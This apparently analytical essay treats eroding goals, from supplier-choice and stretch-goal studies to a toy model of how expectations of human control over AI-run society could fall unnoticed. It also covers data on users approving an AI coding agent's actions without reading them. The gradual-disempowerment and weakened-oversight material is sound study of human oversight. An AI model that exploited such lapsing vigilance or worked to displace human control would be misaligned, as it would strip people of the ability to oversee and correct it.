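A hypothetical shop owner orders from one of three suppliers each month. The suppliers deliver 50%, 70% and 90% of orders on time, but the owner can learn this only by trying them. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the owner keeps a score for each supplier, and every supplier starts at zero. Each month, the owner subtracts the goal from the percentage of orders that the chosen supplier delivered on time, and adds the result to that supplier's score. The owner always picks the supplier with the highest score, and so stays with one that beats the goal and leaves one that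 falls short.

- If the goal stays at 100%, every supplier disappoints and the owner keeps switching. Each supplier's share of the months is inversely proportional to its shortfall, so the best one gets only 65% of them.
- If the goal starts at 40% and the owner happens to try the worst supplier first, that supplier seems good enough. The goal creeps up toward 50%, and the owner never tries another.
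- If the goal starts at 100% and gradually falls toward the best average so far, the owner tries all three. As the goal approaches 90%, the best supplier's shortfall disappears while the others remain 20 and 40 points short. Eventually the owner uses only the best one.

The goal has to fall gradually. If it dropped to 60% after one month with the worst supplier, the owner might settle for the 70% supplier and never discover the best.

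Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove a version for outcomes that vary by chance. If people keep raising their goal above the best average outcome so far, but do so less and less often, they eventually choose the best option almost all the time, whatever goal they started with.

Unlike the ward's goal, this one follows the best average so far, so one bad choice doesn't lower it. The owner's expectations also don't change the percentage the suppliers deliver, whereas the ward's staff work less hard when their goal is lower. Past results are a better guide to what is possible when the goal didn't affect them.

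### Two experiments with stretch goals

*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang et al., 2017) tested whether very ambitious goals improve results. Participants ran a start-up airline through ten simulated years, deciding each quarter on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing and service. If the airline grew faster than it could hire and train staff, service deteriorated and customers left. Participants played three rounds, and the analysis uses the profit they had accumulated by the end of the third.

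The first experiment analysed 39 teams of managers from an executive business course. The second used 59 students, who played alone and earned bonuses for meeting their goals. Gary and colleagues randomly assigned each team or student a moderate goal, which about half of pilot participants had reached, or a stretch goal, which about a tenth had reached.

| Profit in millions of dollars | Teams, moderate goal | Teams, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
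|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | 60 | 315 | 144 | 820 |
| Median | 120 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Mean | 113 | 144 | 149 | 359 |
| Standard deviation | 113 | 219 | 114 | 533 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

The stretch goals had no statistically significant effect on the mean or the median in either experiment. The teams' medians were far apart, but the groups were small and their results overlapped heavily.

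Stretch goals roughly doubled the standard deviation of profit among the teams and more than quadrupled it among the students. Profits under stretch goals were skewed to the right, so a few very high results pulled the mean up. The top fifth of students with a stretch goal averaged $953 million, and the rest averaged $120 million. Profit relative to its variability was lower with stretch goals in both experiments, though the difference was significant only for the students.

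Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with stretch goals reached or nearly reached them. Gary and colleagues conclude that many of the others adopted lower goals of their own, or just tried to avoid bankruptcy, but they don't count how many. Their evidence is how committed the students said they were to the assigned goal. With a stretch goal, average commitment fell from 5.4 before the first round to 4.0 before the third, while with a moderate goal it rose from 5.8 to 6.1.

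Gary and colleagues used these answers to calculate the goals that students were privately pursuing. The average was $438 million in the stretch group, 47% below the assigned goal, and $117 million in the moderate group, 18% below. They calculated each private goal by averaging the assigned goal and the previous round's profit, with the assigned goal weighted by the student's commitment to it. Anyone who had fallen short and was less than fully committed was therefore given a private goal below the assigned one, so the drop in commitment is stronger evidence of erosion than the dollar figures.

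Stretch goals did not significantly change average performance, so the headline of the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance* (2017), goes too far. The goals did change the risk. Gary and colleagues suggest that a venture capital fund might accept this, because one huge success can pay for many failures, but a family whose wealth is mostly in one business might not. A hospital is closer to the family's position, because an excellent ward doesn't make up for a dangerous one.

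The experiments support choosing a moderate goal at the outset when failure is costly. A moderate goal needn't limit people, since the typical team with a $60 million goal earned twice that. The assigned goals never changed, so the experiments don't show whether lowering a stretch goal partway through would help. Gary and colleagues mention that a lower goal might restore commitment or might start an erosion. The closest thing to a test is a simulation by Barlas and Yasarcan, in which a target that management keeps revising did better than a fixed one, but the simulation involved no real people.

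### When circumstances change

A goal that was once right can become too high. Denrell and colleagues model this with a group of people who each choose among a very large number of options, such as product designs. Each option has a payoff between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After each period, each option has a probability q of getting a new random payoff, so a higher q means a less stable environment. People keep their option if its last payoff met their goal. Otherwise, they pick a new one at random, whose payoff averages 0.5.

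Everyone in the group has the same kind of goal, which can take one of three forms:

- An absolute goal is a fixed payoff, such as 0.8.
- An average-based goal is a multiple of the group's average payoff.
- A rank-based goal is to do better than a certain share of the group.

The best absolute goal, meaning the one that gives the group the highest average payoff in the long run, is 1 / (1 + √q). The best average-based goal is always to do at least as well as the average. The best rank-based goal is to beat a share of the group equal to 1 − 1 / (1 + √q).

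| Chance that a payoff changes each period | Best absolute goal | Best average-based goal | Best rank-based goal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | The average | Beat 9% of the group | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.83 | The average | Beat 17% of the group | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.67 | The average | Beat 33% of the group | 0.67 |

The absolute goal should fall as the environment becomes less stable, because a better option soon stops being better and is less worth searching for. Denrell and colleagues' formula for the average payoff under an absolute goal c shows what it costs to keep the old one:

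average payoff = 0.5 × (1 − c² × (1 − q)) / (1 − c × (1 − q))

Suppose q rises from 1% to 25%. If everyone keeps the old goal of 0.91, the average payoff is 0.60, because people keep giving up good options to look for excellent ones that won't last. If they lower the goal to 0.67, the average payoff rises to 0.67. Lowering the goal improves performance here, whereas in the ward it always made performance worse than it would otherwise have been.

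The rank-based goal moves the other way. If people only have to avoid being among the worst, few of them search at any one time. Each time one of the worst finds something better, the level that others must beat goes up a little. In a stable environment, this eventually produces high payoffs, and few people have to accept random payoffs along the way. When payoffs change often, a small number of searchers can't keep up, and more people need to be dissatisfied. This result holds for many distributions of payoffs but can reverse when a few options have vastly higher payoffs than the rest.

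All three kinds of goal give the same average payoff at their best settings, but the average-based goal is easier to use because managers don't need to know how stable the environment is. When conditions become less stable, the average falls and the goal falls with it.

But in a real organisation, the average would fall in the same way if everyone became careless. That can't happen in the model, where people always get the full payoff of the option they choose.

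The goals in this model also don't follow each person's own past results. Denrell and colleagues review earlier models in which they do. In one, slower adjustment improves performance when people's willingness to take risks depends on their past results. In others, people do better when their goals follow their peers' results rather than their own, partly because a goal that has risen with success can make people abandon a very good option. The Systems Thinker calls the upward version of the archetype "soaring" goals and credits it with driving quality improvement, but judging by these models, a goal can also rise too far.

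### Do people feel better after giving up a goal?

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how individuals respond when a goal becomes difficult. People who let go of goals reported slightly less distress (a correlation of −0.12) but also made slightly less progress (−0.13). People who took up new goals reported greater wellbeing (0.26). Those who were generally flexible about their goals also reported greater wellbeing (0.33) and made somewhat more progress (0.16).

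Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Many of the studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether flexibility makes people happier or happier people find it easier to be flexible.

Feeling better is also weak evidence that lowering the goal was right, because the shortfall shrinks whether or not the higher goal was achievable. When an organisation lowers its standards, the people who feel relieved are often not the ones who get the worse service.

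### The evidence for holding the goal

Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, reach the opposite conclusion. They used system dynamics to compare managers' responses to a gap between goal and performance in a case from the Indian two-wheeler industry. Managers who took other corrective action did better in the long run than those who lowered the goal, even when current performance was unsatisfactory. Bagodi and Mahanty advise managers to keep the long-term goal.

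One case can show that this trap exists, but not how common it is. The result of such a simulation also depends on how well corrective action works in the model. If extra effort can always close the gap, holding the goal will nearly always be the better choice.

With a fixed goal, the ward settled at 94 because effort eventually replaced the whole point lost each month. If staff could replace at most 0.8 points a month, however large the shortfall, performance would keep falling by 0.2 points a month even though the goal never moved.

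| After five years, with limited effort | Performance | Shortfall staff feel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 85.1 | 14.9 |
| Goal that adjusts over 24 months | 84.2 | 4.8 |

Holding the goal has raised performance by less than one point and left a shortfall three times as large. It might still be worthwhile if the larger shortfall led the hospital to hire more nurses, which would raise the limit on effort. If nobody can raise the limit, the fixed goal mostly produces frustration.

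So Bagodi and Mahanty's advice is sound where people can close the gap but are tempted not to. The bank probably fits, since its staff had recently been spending the longer time on each order, and the shorter time appears to have reduced its loan sales. The advice is less useful when the goal was never achievable.

### Informed revision and erosion

The cases above suggest that lowering a goal is an informed revision if evidence about feasibility or value would justify it to someone who never saw the recent decline in performance, and erosion if that decline is the only reason for it.

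Applying this test means asking what standard an outsider would set from scratch. The outsider knows what the work requires, what resources are available and what users gain from better performance, but has not seen the last few years' results. If the outsider would choose the lower standard, the revision is informed.

| Reason for lowering the help desk's standard from 90% to 70% | Verdict |
|---|---|
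| Even with every post filled and everyone working at full effort, the desk can't exceed 70%. | Informed, because it concerns feasibility |
| Customers hardly mind waiting a few minutes, and the money would help them more elsewhere. | Informed, because it concerns value |
| The desk has answered 70% of calls in time for a year, and people have got used to it. | Erosion |
| Other help desks also answer about 70% in time. | Unclear until someone checks whether they have declined too |

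The test allows past performance as evidence, but anyone relying on that evidence needs to know how much effort was behind it. The ward that fell to 68.5 in five years would have stayed at 94 with a fixed goal, so its low score mostly reflected the lower goal, though its manager might reasonably conclude that about 70 was the best it could do. In the ward with limited effort, staff with a fixed goal were doing all they could and still fell to 85, which is evidence of what was feasible.

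A decline can also be a good reason to review a standard. If the review finds that the old standard was unrealistic, revising it is an informed decision, even though the decline prompted it. At the bank, a gain in efficiency would have justified the shorter time per order, but an outsider would first have asked for evidence that customers were getting the same service.

Sometimes people need a temporary, easier target rather than a lower standard. In Barlas and Yasarcan's revised-target policy, management lowers the target for a time but keeps the ideal of 1,000. A help desk could aim for 75% next quarter and still report its results against 90%.

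The Systems Thinker warns that people often excuse lowering a goal by telling themselves they will restore it when things settle down. If a reduction is meant to be temporary, managers can write down what would end it, such as filling vacant posts. Once those posts are filled, anyone who wants to keep the lower standard has to give a new reason.

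## How fast could expectations of human control fall as AI takes over functions?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought. For example, a government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to steer society through votes, strikes and spending. Companies and countries that keep humans closely involved may fall behind those that don't, so the pressure to hand over more decisions continues even if nobody wants the end result.

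According to Kulveit and colleagues, people would not necessarily notice and stop their loss of control, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing governments and public opinion. A floating goal could be another reason. If people judge their control by what they have recently had, they may feel only a small part of what they have lost.

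To see how small, let P be the percentage of decisions in some area of life that humans really control, and G the percentage they expect to control. Both start at 100. T is again the goal adjustment time, now in years, and it reflects both people who change their minds and newcomers who never knew anything else.

No published model seems to contain both quantities. The closest models describe how AI affects human abilities. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human cognitive capacity, data quality and the capability of AI models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI weakens or strengthens human reasoning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that defines it clearly.

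The scenarios below are therefore illustrations, with rates and thresholds chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Real figures would require data on both P and T. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI spends without supervision, which would help to measure P. To estimate T, researchers would have to ask people each year how much control they expect to have.

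### When people only watch

Suppose control falls by a steady r points a year and nobody resists. Starting from zero, the gap between G and P after t years is

gap = r × T × (1 − e^(−t/T))

As on the ward when nobody acted, the gap never exceeds r × T, however much control people have lost.

Now suppose people object only when the gap reaches 8 points. The table shows when that happens if control falls by 5 points a year.

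| Goal adjustment time | Upper limit of the gap | Years until people object | Control lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations never adjust | None | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 years | 50 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 5 years | 25 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 2 years | 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 1.7 years | 8.5 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | Never | – |

People never object if the adjustment time, T, is 1.6 years or less, because r × T then doesn't exceed the threshold. If T is slightly longer, they do object, but late. With T at six months, humans would control 5% of decisions after 19 years and would expect to control 7.5%.

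Whether people object depends on how fast they lose control relative to how fast their expectations adjust. People with an adjustment time (T) of six months would object if control fell by more than 16 points a year. At the bank's adjustment time of 18.8 weeks, the loss would have to exceed 22 points a year. However, there is no particular reason to think that people give up control as readily as loan officers gave up minutes.

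The calculation also assumes that control declines smoothly. If the same loss came as one 10-point step every two years, even people with an adjustment time (T) of six months would object on the first day. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a smooth loss, in which people make many small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. A short adjustment time does most to prevent objection when the loss is gradual like this.

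### When the loss accelerates

AI might take over functions faster and faster. Suppose the total amount of control lost grows exponentially at a rate g, which is 0.69 if it doubles every year. The gap then settles at a constant share of the total loss. Call this share k. Each year the loss adds g times the total to the gap, adjustment removes k / T times the total, and the gap itself must grow by g × k times the total to keep its share constant. So g × k = g − k / T, which gives

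share of the loss still felt = g × T / (1 + g × T)

If the loss doubles every year, people with a T of two years still feel 58% of everything they have lost, and people with a T of six months feel 26%. If the loss grows at a steady rate, the share they feel keeps shrinking, and after ten years it is down to 20% for people with a T of two years.

When the loss accelerates, the gap grows with it and therefore crosses any threshold that is low enough. The next table keeps the threshold of 8 points and assumes the doubling continues until no control is left.

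| Loss doubles every | Goal adjustment time | Share of the loss still felt | Control lost when people object | Years left until all control is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 32% | 25 | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 6 months | 10% | 77 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 58% | 14 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 26% | 31 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 73% | 11 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 41% | 20 | 1.2 |

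People find it harder to get used to a rapid takeover than a slow one, so they object after losing less control. A rapid takeover still isn't safer, because they also have less time to act. For people who adjust within six months, however, the slowest and fastest takeovers in the table leave about the same time to act after they object, a little over a year. In the slow takeover, they have already lost 77 points of control by then, and in the fast one, they lose the remaining control quickly.

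Exponential growth would have to stop at 100 points, and it would probably slow earlier, when only the functions hardest to automate were left. As it slowed, the gap would begin to close even though nobody had regained any control. Strong dissatisfaction might then last only a few years, and anyone who wanted to use it to change course would have to do so in that time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, and replies in part that AI may advance too quickly for that. Adapting here means learning to supervise AI well. People can also adapt by lowering their expectations, and rapid progress leaves less time for either kind of adaptation. A slower pace would help people who used the time to learn, but would also give everyone longer to get used to having less control.

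### When expectations drive resistance

People who feel a shortfall may respond by passing laws, bargaining with employers, or taking work back from AI. The equations are then the same as for the hospital ward with a steady drain. Suppose competition removes 10 points of control a year (L) and resistance closes the gap with a correction time of three years (A). As in the ward, control eventually falls at a rate of L × A / (A + T).

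| Goal adjustment time | Gap people end up feeling | Fall in control per year | Control after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations never adjust | 30 | 0 | 71 |
| 10 years | 23 | 2.3 | 59 |
| 2 years | 12 | 6 | 35 |
| 6 months | 4 | 8.6 | 14 |

With T at two years, people respond to the 12-point gap with enough resistance to win back 4 of the 10 points lost each year. With T at ten years, they win back 7.7. With T at six months, they win back only 1.4, and would win back nothing if they acted only on gaps of 8 points or more.

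These figures assume that resistance stays equally effective, which is doubtful if people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. In Park, Kim and Han's *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human skill (H) and the share of work people delegate to AI (D) both run from 0 to 1, and skill changes at a rate of

α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the second represents forgetting. If people stopped using AI altogether, those whose skill had fallen to 0.05 would relearn at less than a quarter of the speed of those whose skill was still 0.5.

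Park and colleagues cite some worrying evidence. After 12 weeks of colonoscopies with AI assistance, for example, experienced endoscopists detected precancerous growths 21% less often when working without it. Their model is less well supported than the idea behind it. In each of four fields, they chose the rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, so the model was bound to match it. A broader test used internet adoption to explain school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but much else changed there over the same two decades. The model also predicts that human skill will collapse once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, a level GPT-4 had reached by March 2023 on the benchmarks they use.

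Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a slower route to the same problem. People learn to check expert work by first doing routine work. If AI takes the junior jobs, fewer people will later be able to oversee it, just when there is more to oversee.

The scenario represents loss of skill as a longer correction time, A. If A doubles from three years to six, control falls by 7.5 points a year instead of 6 for people with a T of two years, and by 3.8 instead of 2.3 for those with a T of ten. For people whose expectations never adjust, control settles at 40 instead of 70. If A reaches ten years, their control settles at zero.

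*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes a "surrender threshold" beyond which people find it hard to take back autonomy. It suggests that experts approach this threshold more slowly in their own field. If that is right, A would stay low for a while and then rise steeply, and early resistance would help much more than late resistance. One remedy is regular practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved most of their skill.

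### Control has several parts

The scenarios treat control as a single percentage, which is probably their weakest assumption. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether someone has control depends on who they are and the level at which it is assessed. A delivery company does not decide how its drivers steer or park, but it is still in control if the parcels arrive on time.

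A simple count of decisions doesn't measure this. If an AI system made 900 of a hospital's 1,000 daily scheduling decisions, P would be 10%, but doctors who set its priorities and can overrule it may still control everything they care about. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) suggests asking separately who carries out the steps, who sets the goals and criteria, who checks the results and who makes the final judgment. The opposite of the hospital case is also possible, since someone who does most of the steps by hand may have no criteria of their own.

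Each of these functions could have its own P, G and T. Within months, people might stop expecting to write their own routine letters, but they might still expect to choose their own government decades later. A fall in average expectations of control would then be less worrying than an equal fall for the function that matters most. Expectations of what AI produces can rise while expectations of control fall. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that users judged unchanged AI models more harshly over time.

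Another difficulty is that people react to the control they think they have. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI tool had reportedly generated the slogan. Humans formally controlled the campaign through a four-stage approval process involving seven people, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval.

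People who believe that P is still 100 feel no gap and do not object, even though their expectations have not eroded. From outside, they look just like people whose expectations have fallen, but the remedies differ. People who are mistaken about how much they control may object as soon as somebody shows them the true figure, while those who have come to expect that figure probably won't.

The second kind of ignorance may be common. Kulveit and colleagues point out that much human influence is implicit, because it comes from institutions needing people to function. Nobody has ever lived without this kind of influence, so it is hard to appreciate, and few people can have a definite expectation of how much they ought to have.

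### Rules that hold expectations in place

So far the expected level of control has depended only on past experience. A law that requires a human to make certain decisions gives people an outside standard (E). Suppose the law demands full human control and has a weight of w in people's expectations, while memory of recent control has the rest. If people only watch, the gap after the first few years is about

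gap = w × r × t + (1 − w) × r × T

The first term keeps growing for as long as control keeps falling. With a loss of 5 points a year, a T of six months and no law, people never reach the threshold of 8 points. If a law has a tenth of the weight, they reach it after 11.5 years and a loss of 58 points. If it has half the weight, they reach it after 2.7 years and a loss of 14 points. Even a weak outside standard eventually brings people to the threshold, but only a fairly strong one does so in time to be useful.

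When people also resist, control settles at E − L × A / w, the formula used earlier for the ward. With a drain (L) of 10 points a year and a correction time (A) of three years, control settles at 70 if people give the law full weight (w = 1) and at 40 if they give it half. At half weight, then, the drain removes more than half of the control the law was meant to protect. At a weight of 0.3 or less, no control is left.

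Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that keeps the rule may lose out to countries that don't. A company might also still require a human to sign every decision but let that person stop reading them, so that the formal standard would hold while real control kept falling.

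The standard can drift too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, that people come to regard breaking a safety norm as normal when an organisation does it repeatedly and nothing terrible happens. It also describes how regulators can become less adversarial toward the industry they supervise. If lawmakers revise E to match current practice, the extra term in the gap shrinks and may eventually disappear.

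An outside standard is harder to find for society as a whole than for a hospital, which can compare itself with other hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues note that many large systems have no external reference points for measuring how well they serve people. Humanity can compare itself only with its own past, unless some countries keep more control than others and so show that more control is possible.

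### Delegation that people want

Some falls in P are harmless. People gladly stopped doing long multiplication by hand once they had calculators, and nobody feels disempowered because matches have left them unable to light a fire with sticks. Chin and colleagues suggest that delegation is harmless when the delegate is reliable and people seldom need the skill they give up. In such cases, an outsider who had never seen the decline would also choose the lower level of control, which is the test described in the previous section.

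However, delegation that people want can keep them from objecting to delegation they don't want. Suppose people are glad to hand over 3 of the 5 points of control lost each year and immediately lower their expectations by that amount. Only the other 2 points widen the gap, so its upper limit is 2 × T. If T is two years, that limit is 4 points, half of the threshold. People who would have objected after 3.2 years now never object, even though they still lose 2 points a year that they wanted to keep.

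*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that people are all too eager to trade freedom for convenience. If so, people in the scenario would want most of the loss when it happened, and might regret it only later, if at all. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. Until there is an answer, a measured fall in P can't show how much control people have lost against their will.

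Chin and colleagues describe goals as a hierarchy in which changing a lower goal can protect a higher one. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can book a later flight and save most of the holiday, but may lose the whole trip by insisting on the original flight. So lowering a goal can help people keep control, and being unable to change goals is one way to lose it. But people also lose control if they give up at the first failure, or replace a goal with one that no longer serves their higher aims.

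For AI, this means asking what purpose reducing expectations of human control serves. A hospital that lets AI write the staff rota so that doctors have more time for patients has changed a lower goal to serve a higher one. If it later lets AI decide which patients matter most, only because the doctors have stopped following the details, it has given up the higher goal too.

If control means achieving goals, people whose goals simply follow what happens might seem to be in perfect control, because they will always achieve them. Chin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by excluding goals that would come true without any action. A goal that has sunk to the level of current performance nearly meets that description. Their account also compares lower goals with higher ones, but this helps only as long as the highest goals stay fixed. If those float too, people have no higher goal in their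 own hierarchy to compare them with.

Chin and colleagues argue that it may be an advantage for humanity's highest goals to change slowly. Religions and international agreements have mostly changed gradually, which gave people time to see whether the new goals did them any good. Chin and colleagues are in effect recommending a long adjustment time, which, as on the ward, helps only if the past was better than the present.

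### Would the public stay passive?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback loops that worsen the danger but none that would limit it. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

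He also draws on reactance theory in psychology, which holds that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it. In the scenario, reactance would make people respond more strongly to a given gap, shortening the correction time, A. It would help little where expectations adjust quickly, because people must first feel a loss. With a T of six months, the gap in the resistance scenario is only about 4 points. The objection is therefore strongest where people adjust slowly or where control disappears in large, visible steps.

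Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Strikes work because employers need workers, and governments fear unrest partly because their police and soldiers may refuse orders. AI could weaken both sources of power. Resistance would then become less effective as P falls, which is another reason for A to grow. The historical cases show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

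His point about differences within and between societies is harder to answer. The scenarios use the same T and threshold for everyone, but some people would object within two years and others never, and the first group might persuade the second. Countries also differ in their laws, their labour protections and how much the state controls the economy, so L, A and w would differ too. A global average could fall smoothly while some countries reversed the decline and others lost control much faster.

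The most original part of the critique concerns anticipation. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI set off before the technology arrives. The scenarios leave out such anticipation because people in them react only to control they have already lost. If people instead compared their expectations with the control they will have h years from now on the current trend, the gap would grow by r × h. With a loss of 5 points a year and a T of six months, people without foresight never object, but the same people would object after about ten months, when only 4 points are gone, if they looked 1.2 years ahead.

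Anticipation can also weaken resistance. If people treat the forecast as settled and lower their expectations toward it in advance, the gap levels off at r × (T − h) instead of r × T, where h is how far ahead they look. With T at two years and h at 1.2 years, the limit falls from 10 points to 4, and people who would have objected no longer do. Forecasts of lost control could therefore provoke resistance or weaken it, depending on whether people see them as warnings or as inevitable.

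Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. A small shock could cause such unrest if the gap had already levelled off just below the threshold. A steady loss alone would not, because the gap would stay at that level. In the first scenario, people with a T of 1.5 years never object to losing 5 points a year, because their gap stops at 7.5. But they would object at once if a visible failure or a large wave of job losses suddenly took away another point of control. Observers who had seen years of apparent acceptance would find the reaction out of proportion to the event.

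## What has been observed of people's standards as they hand work to AI?

The scenarios in the previous section used a wide range of adjustment times because nobody has measured how fast people change their minds about how much human control is necessary. Most of the available data are instead about how much people check an AI system's work or how well they can still check it.

People's beliefs about how much checking is necessary, the checking they actually do, and their skill can change separately. A programmer may believe that someone should read every command an AI system runs, and still click "approve" without reading because it is late in the day. A doctor may lose some skill but keep the same standard. Only the belief about how much checking is necessary corresponds to the goal (G) in the model. Actual checking is closer to performance (P), and a loss of skill lengthens the correction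 time (A).

### How much people check

The most detailed data on checking come from Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

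Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the tool), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but some of the increase may be automatic. Someone who has turned off the permission prompts can correct the tool only by interrupting it. Many interruptions also have little to do with supervision. In 17% of cases the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

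People may also check less because there is less to correct. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

### An adjustment time in sessions

If automatic approval rises by exponential smoothing, the two figures give an adjustment time, but only with an assumption about where the rise will end. If F is the share of sessions at which it levels off, then

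T = −750 / ln((F − 0.40) / (F − 0.20))

| Automatic approval levels off at | Adjustment time in sessions | Longest equivalent for these users |
|---|---|---|
| 42% of sessions | 310 | 2 months |
| 50% | 680 | 4.5 months |
| 60% | 1,080 | 7 months |
| 100% | 2,610 | 17 months |

The last column is based on the study's dates. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within five months, averaging about five a day or more. Someone who uses the tool once a week might take years to change as much, or might change just as quickly if time matters more than practice.

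One of these values is close to the 4.3 months at the bank, but this means little because the result depends so heavily on F. The calculation also assumes that individual users changed. Suppose instead that a fifth of new users always let the tool run without asking, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of experienced users. A difference like that wouldn't be surprising, since people who turn off the prompts avoid a lot of tedious clicking.

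Even if individuals did change their behavior, their standards may have stayed the same. Every new user starts with the prompts on, and some probably want fewer from the first day but take a while to change the settings. Their checking would then fall toward a goal that was low all along, so the curve would measure the correction time, A, instead of T.

At the bank, Oliva and Sterman avoided a similar problem by comparing weeks with the same work pressure. A similar study of AI use would compare sessions with equally risky tasks and equally reliable models. If people checked less in the later sessions, their standard would probably have fallen. This comparison is difficult while models keep improving, because a user who trusts a better model more may be applying the same standard as before.

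### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier cited an approval rate of 93%. If both figures count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but the users and the models had changed too. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

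An experiment gives stronger evidence of inattention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the tool, and at one point in each session it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user.

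Still, people's standard for an acceptable command is unlikely to fall by two-thirds in one session. They were more likely tired or bored, and a break might have restored their attention. Using the refusal rate as a measure of their standard, and assuming it was heading toward zero, would give an adjustment time of about 40 prompts, but that figure would probably reflect fatigue instead of a change in the standard.

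Settings are somewhat better evidence of what people want, because users choose them deliberately. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. But these users may have wanted a better check than constant prompts.

Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Users can still choose manual approval. If people take the default as a guide to how much checking is normal, it acts as an outside standard (E), and Anthropic has moved it toward what many users were already doing. In the ward model, the ward lost its protection when a regulator revised its standard in this way.

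There is a good argument for the change, though. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, more than six times as many as the testers did. If it works as well in ordinary use, an outsider unfamiliar with users' habits might also prefer it, so this could be an informed revision. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

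The example also shows why a question about standards has to be specific. A user who accepts auto mode may care as much as ever about stopping dangerous commands, and may only have stopped believing that a human has to catch them.

### Could poor oversight make later oversight worse?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's research and contains no new measurements. In one study it cites, experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users reported that supervising an agent had become tedious.

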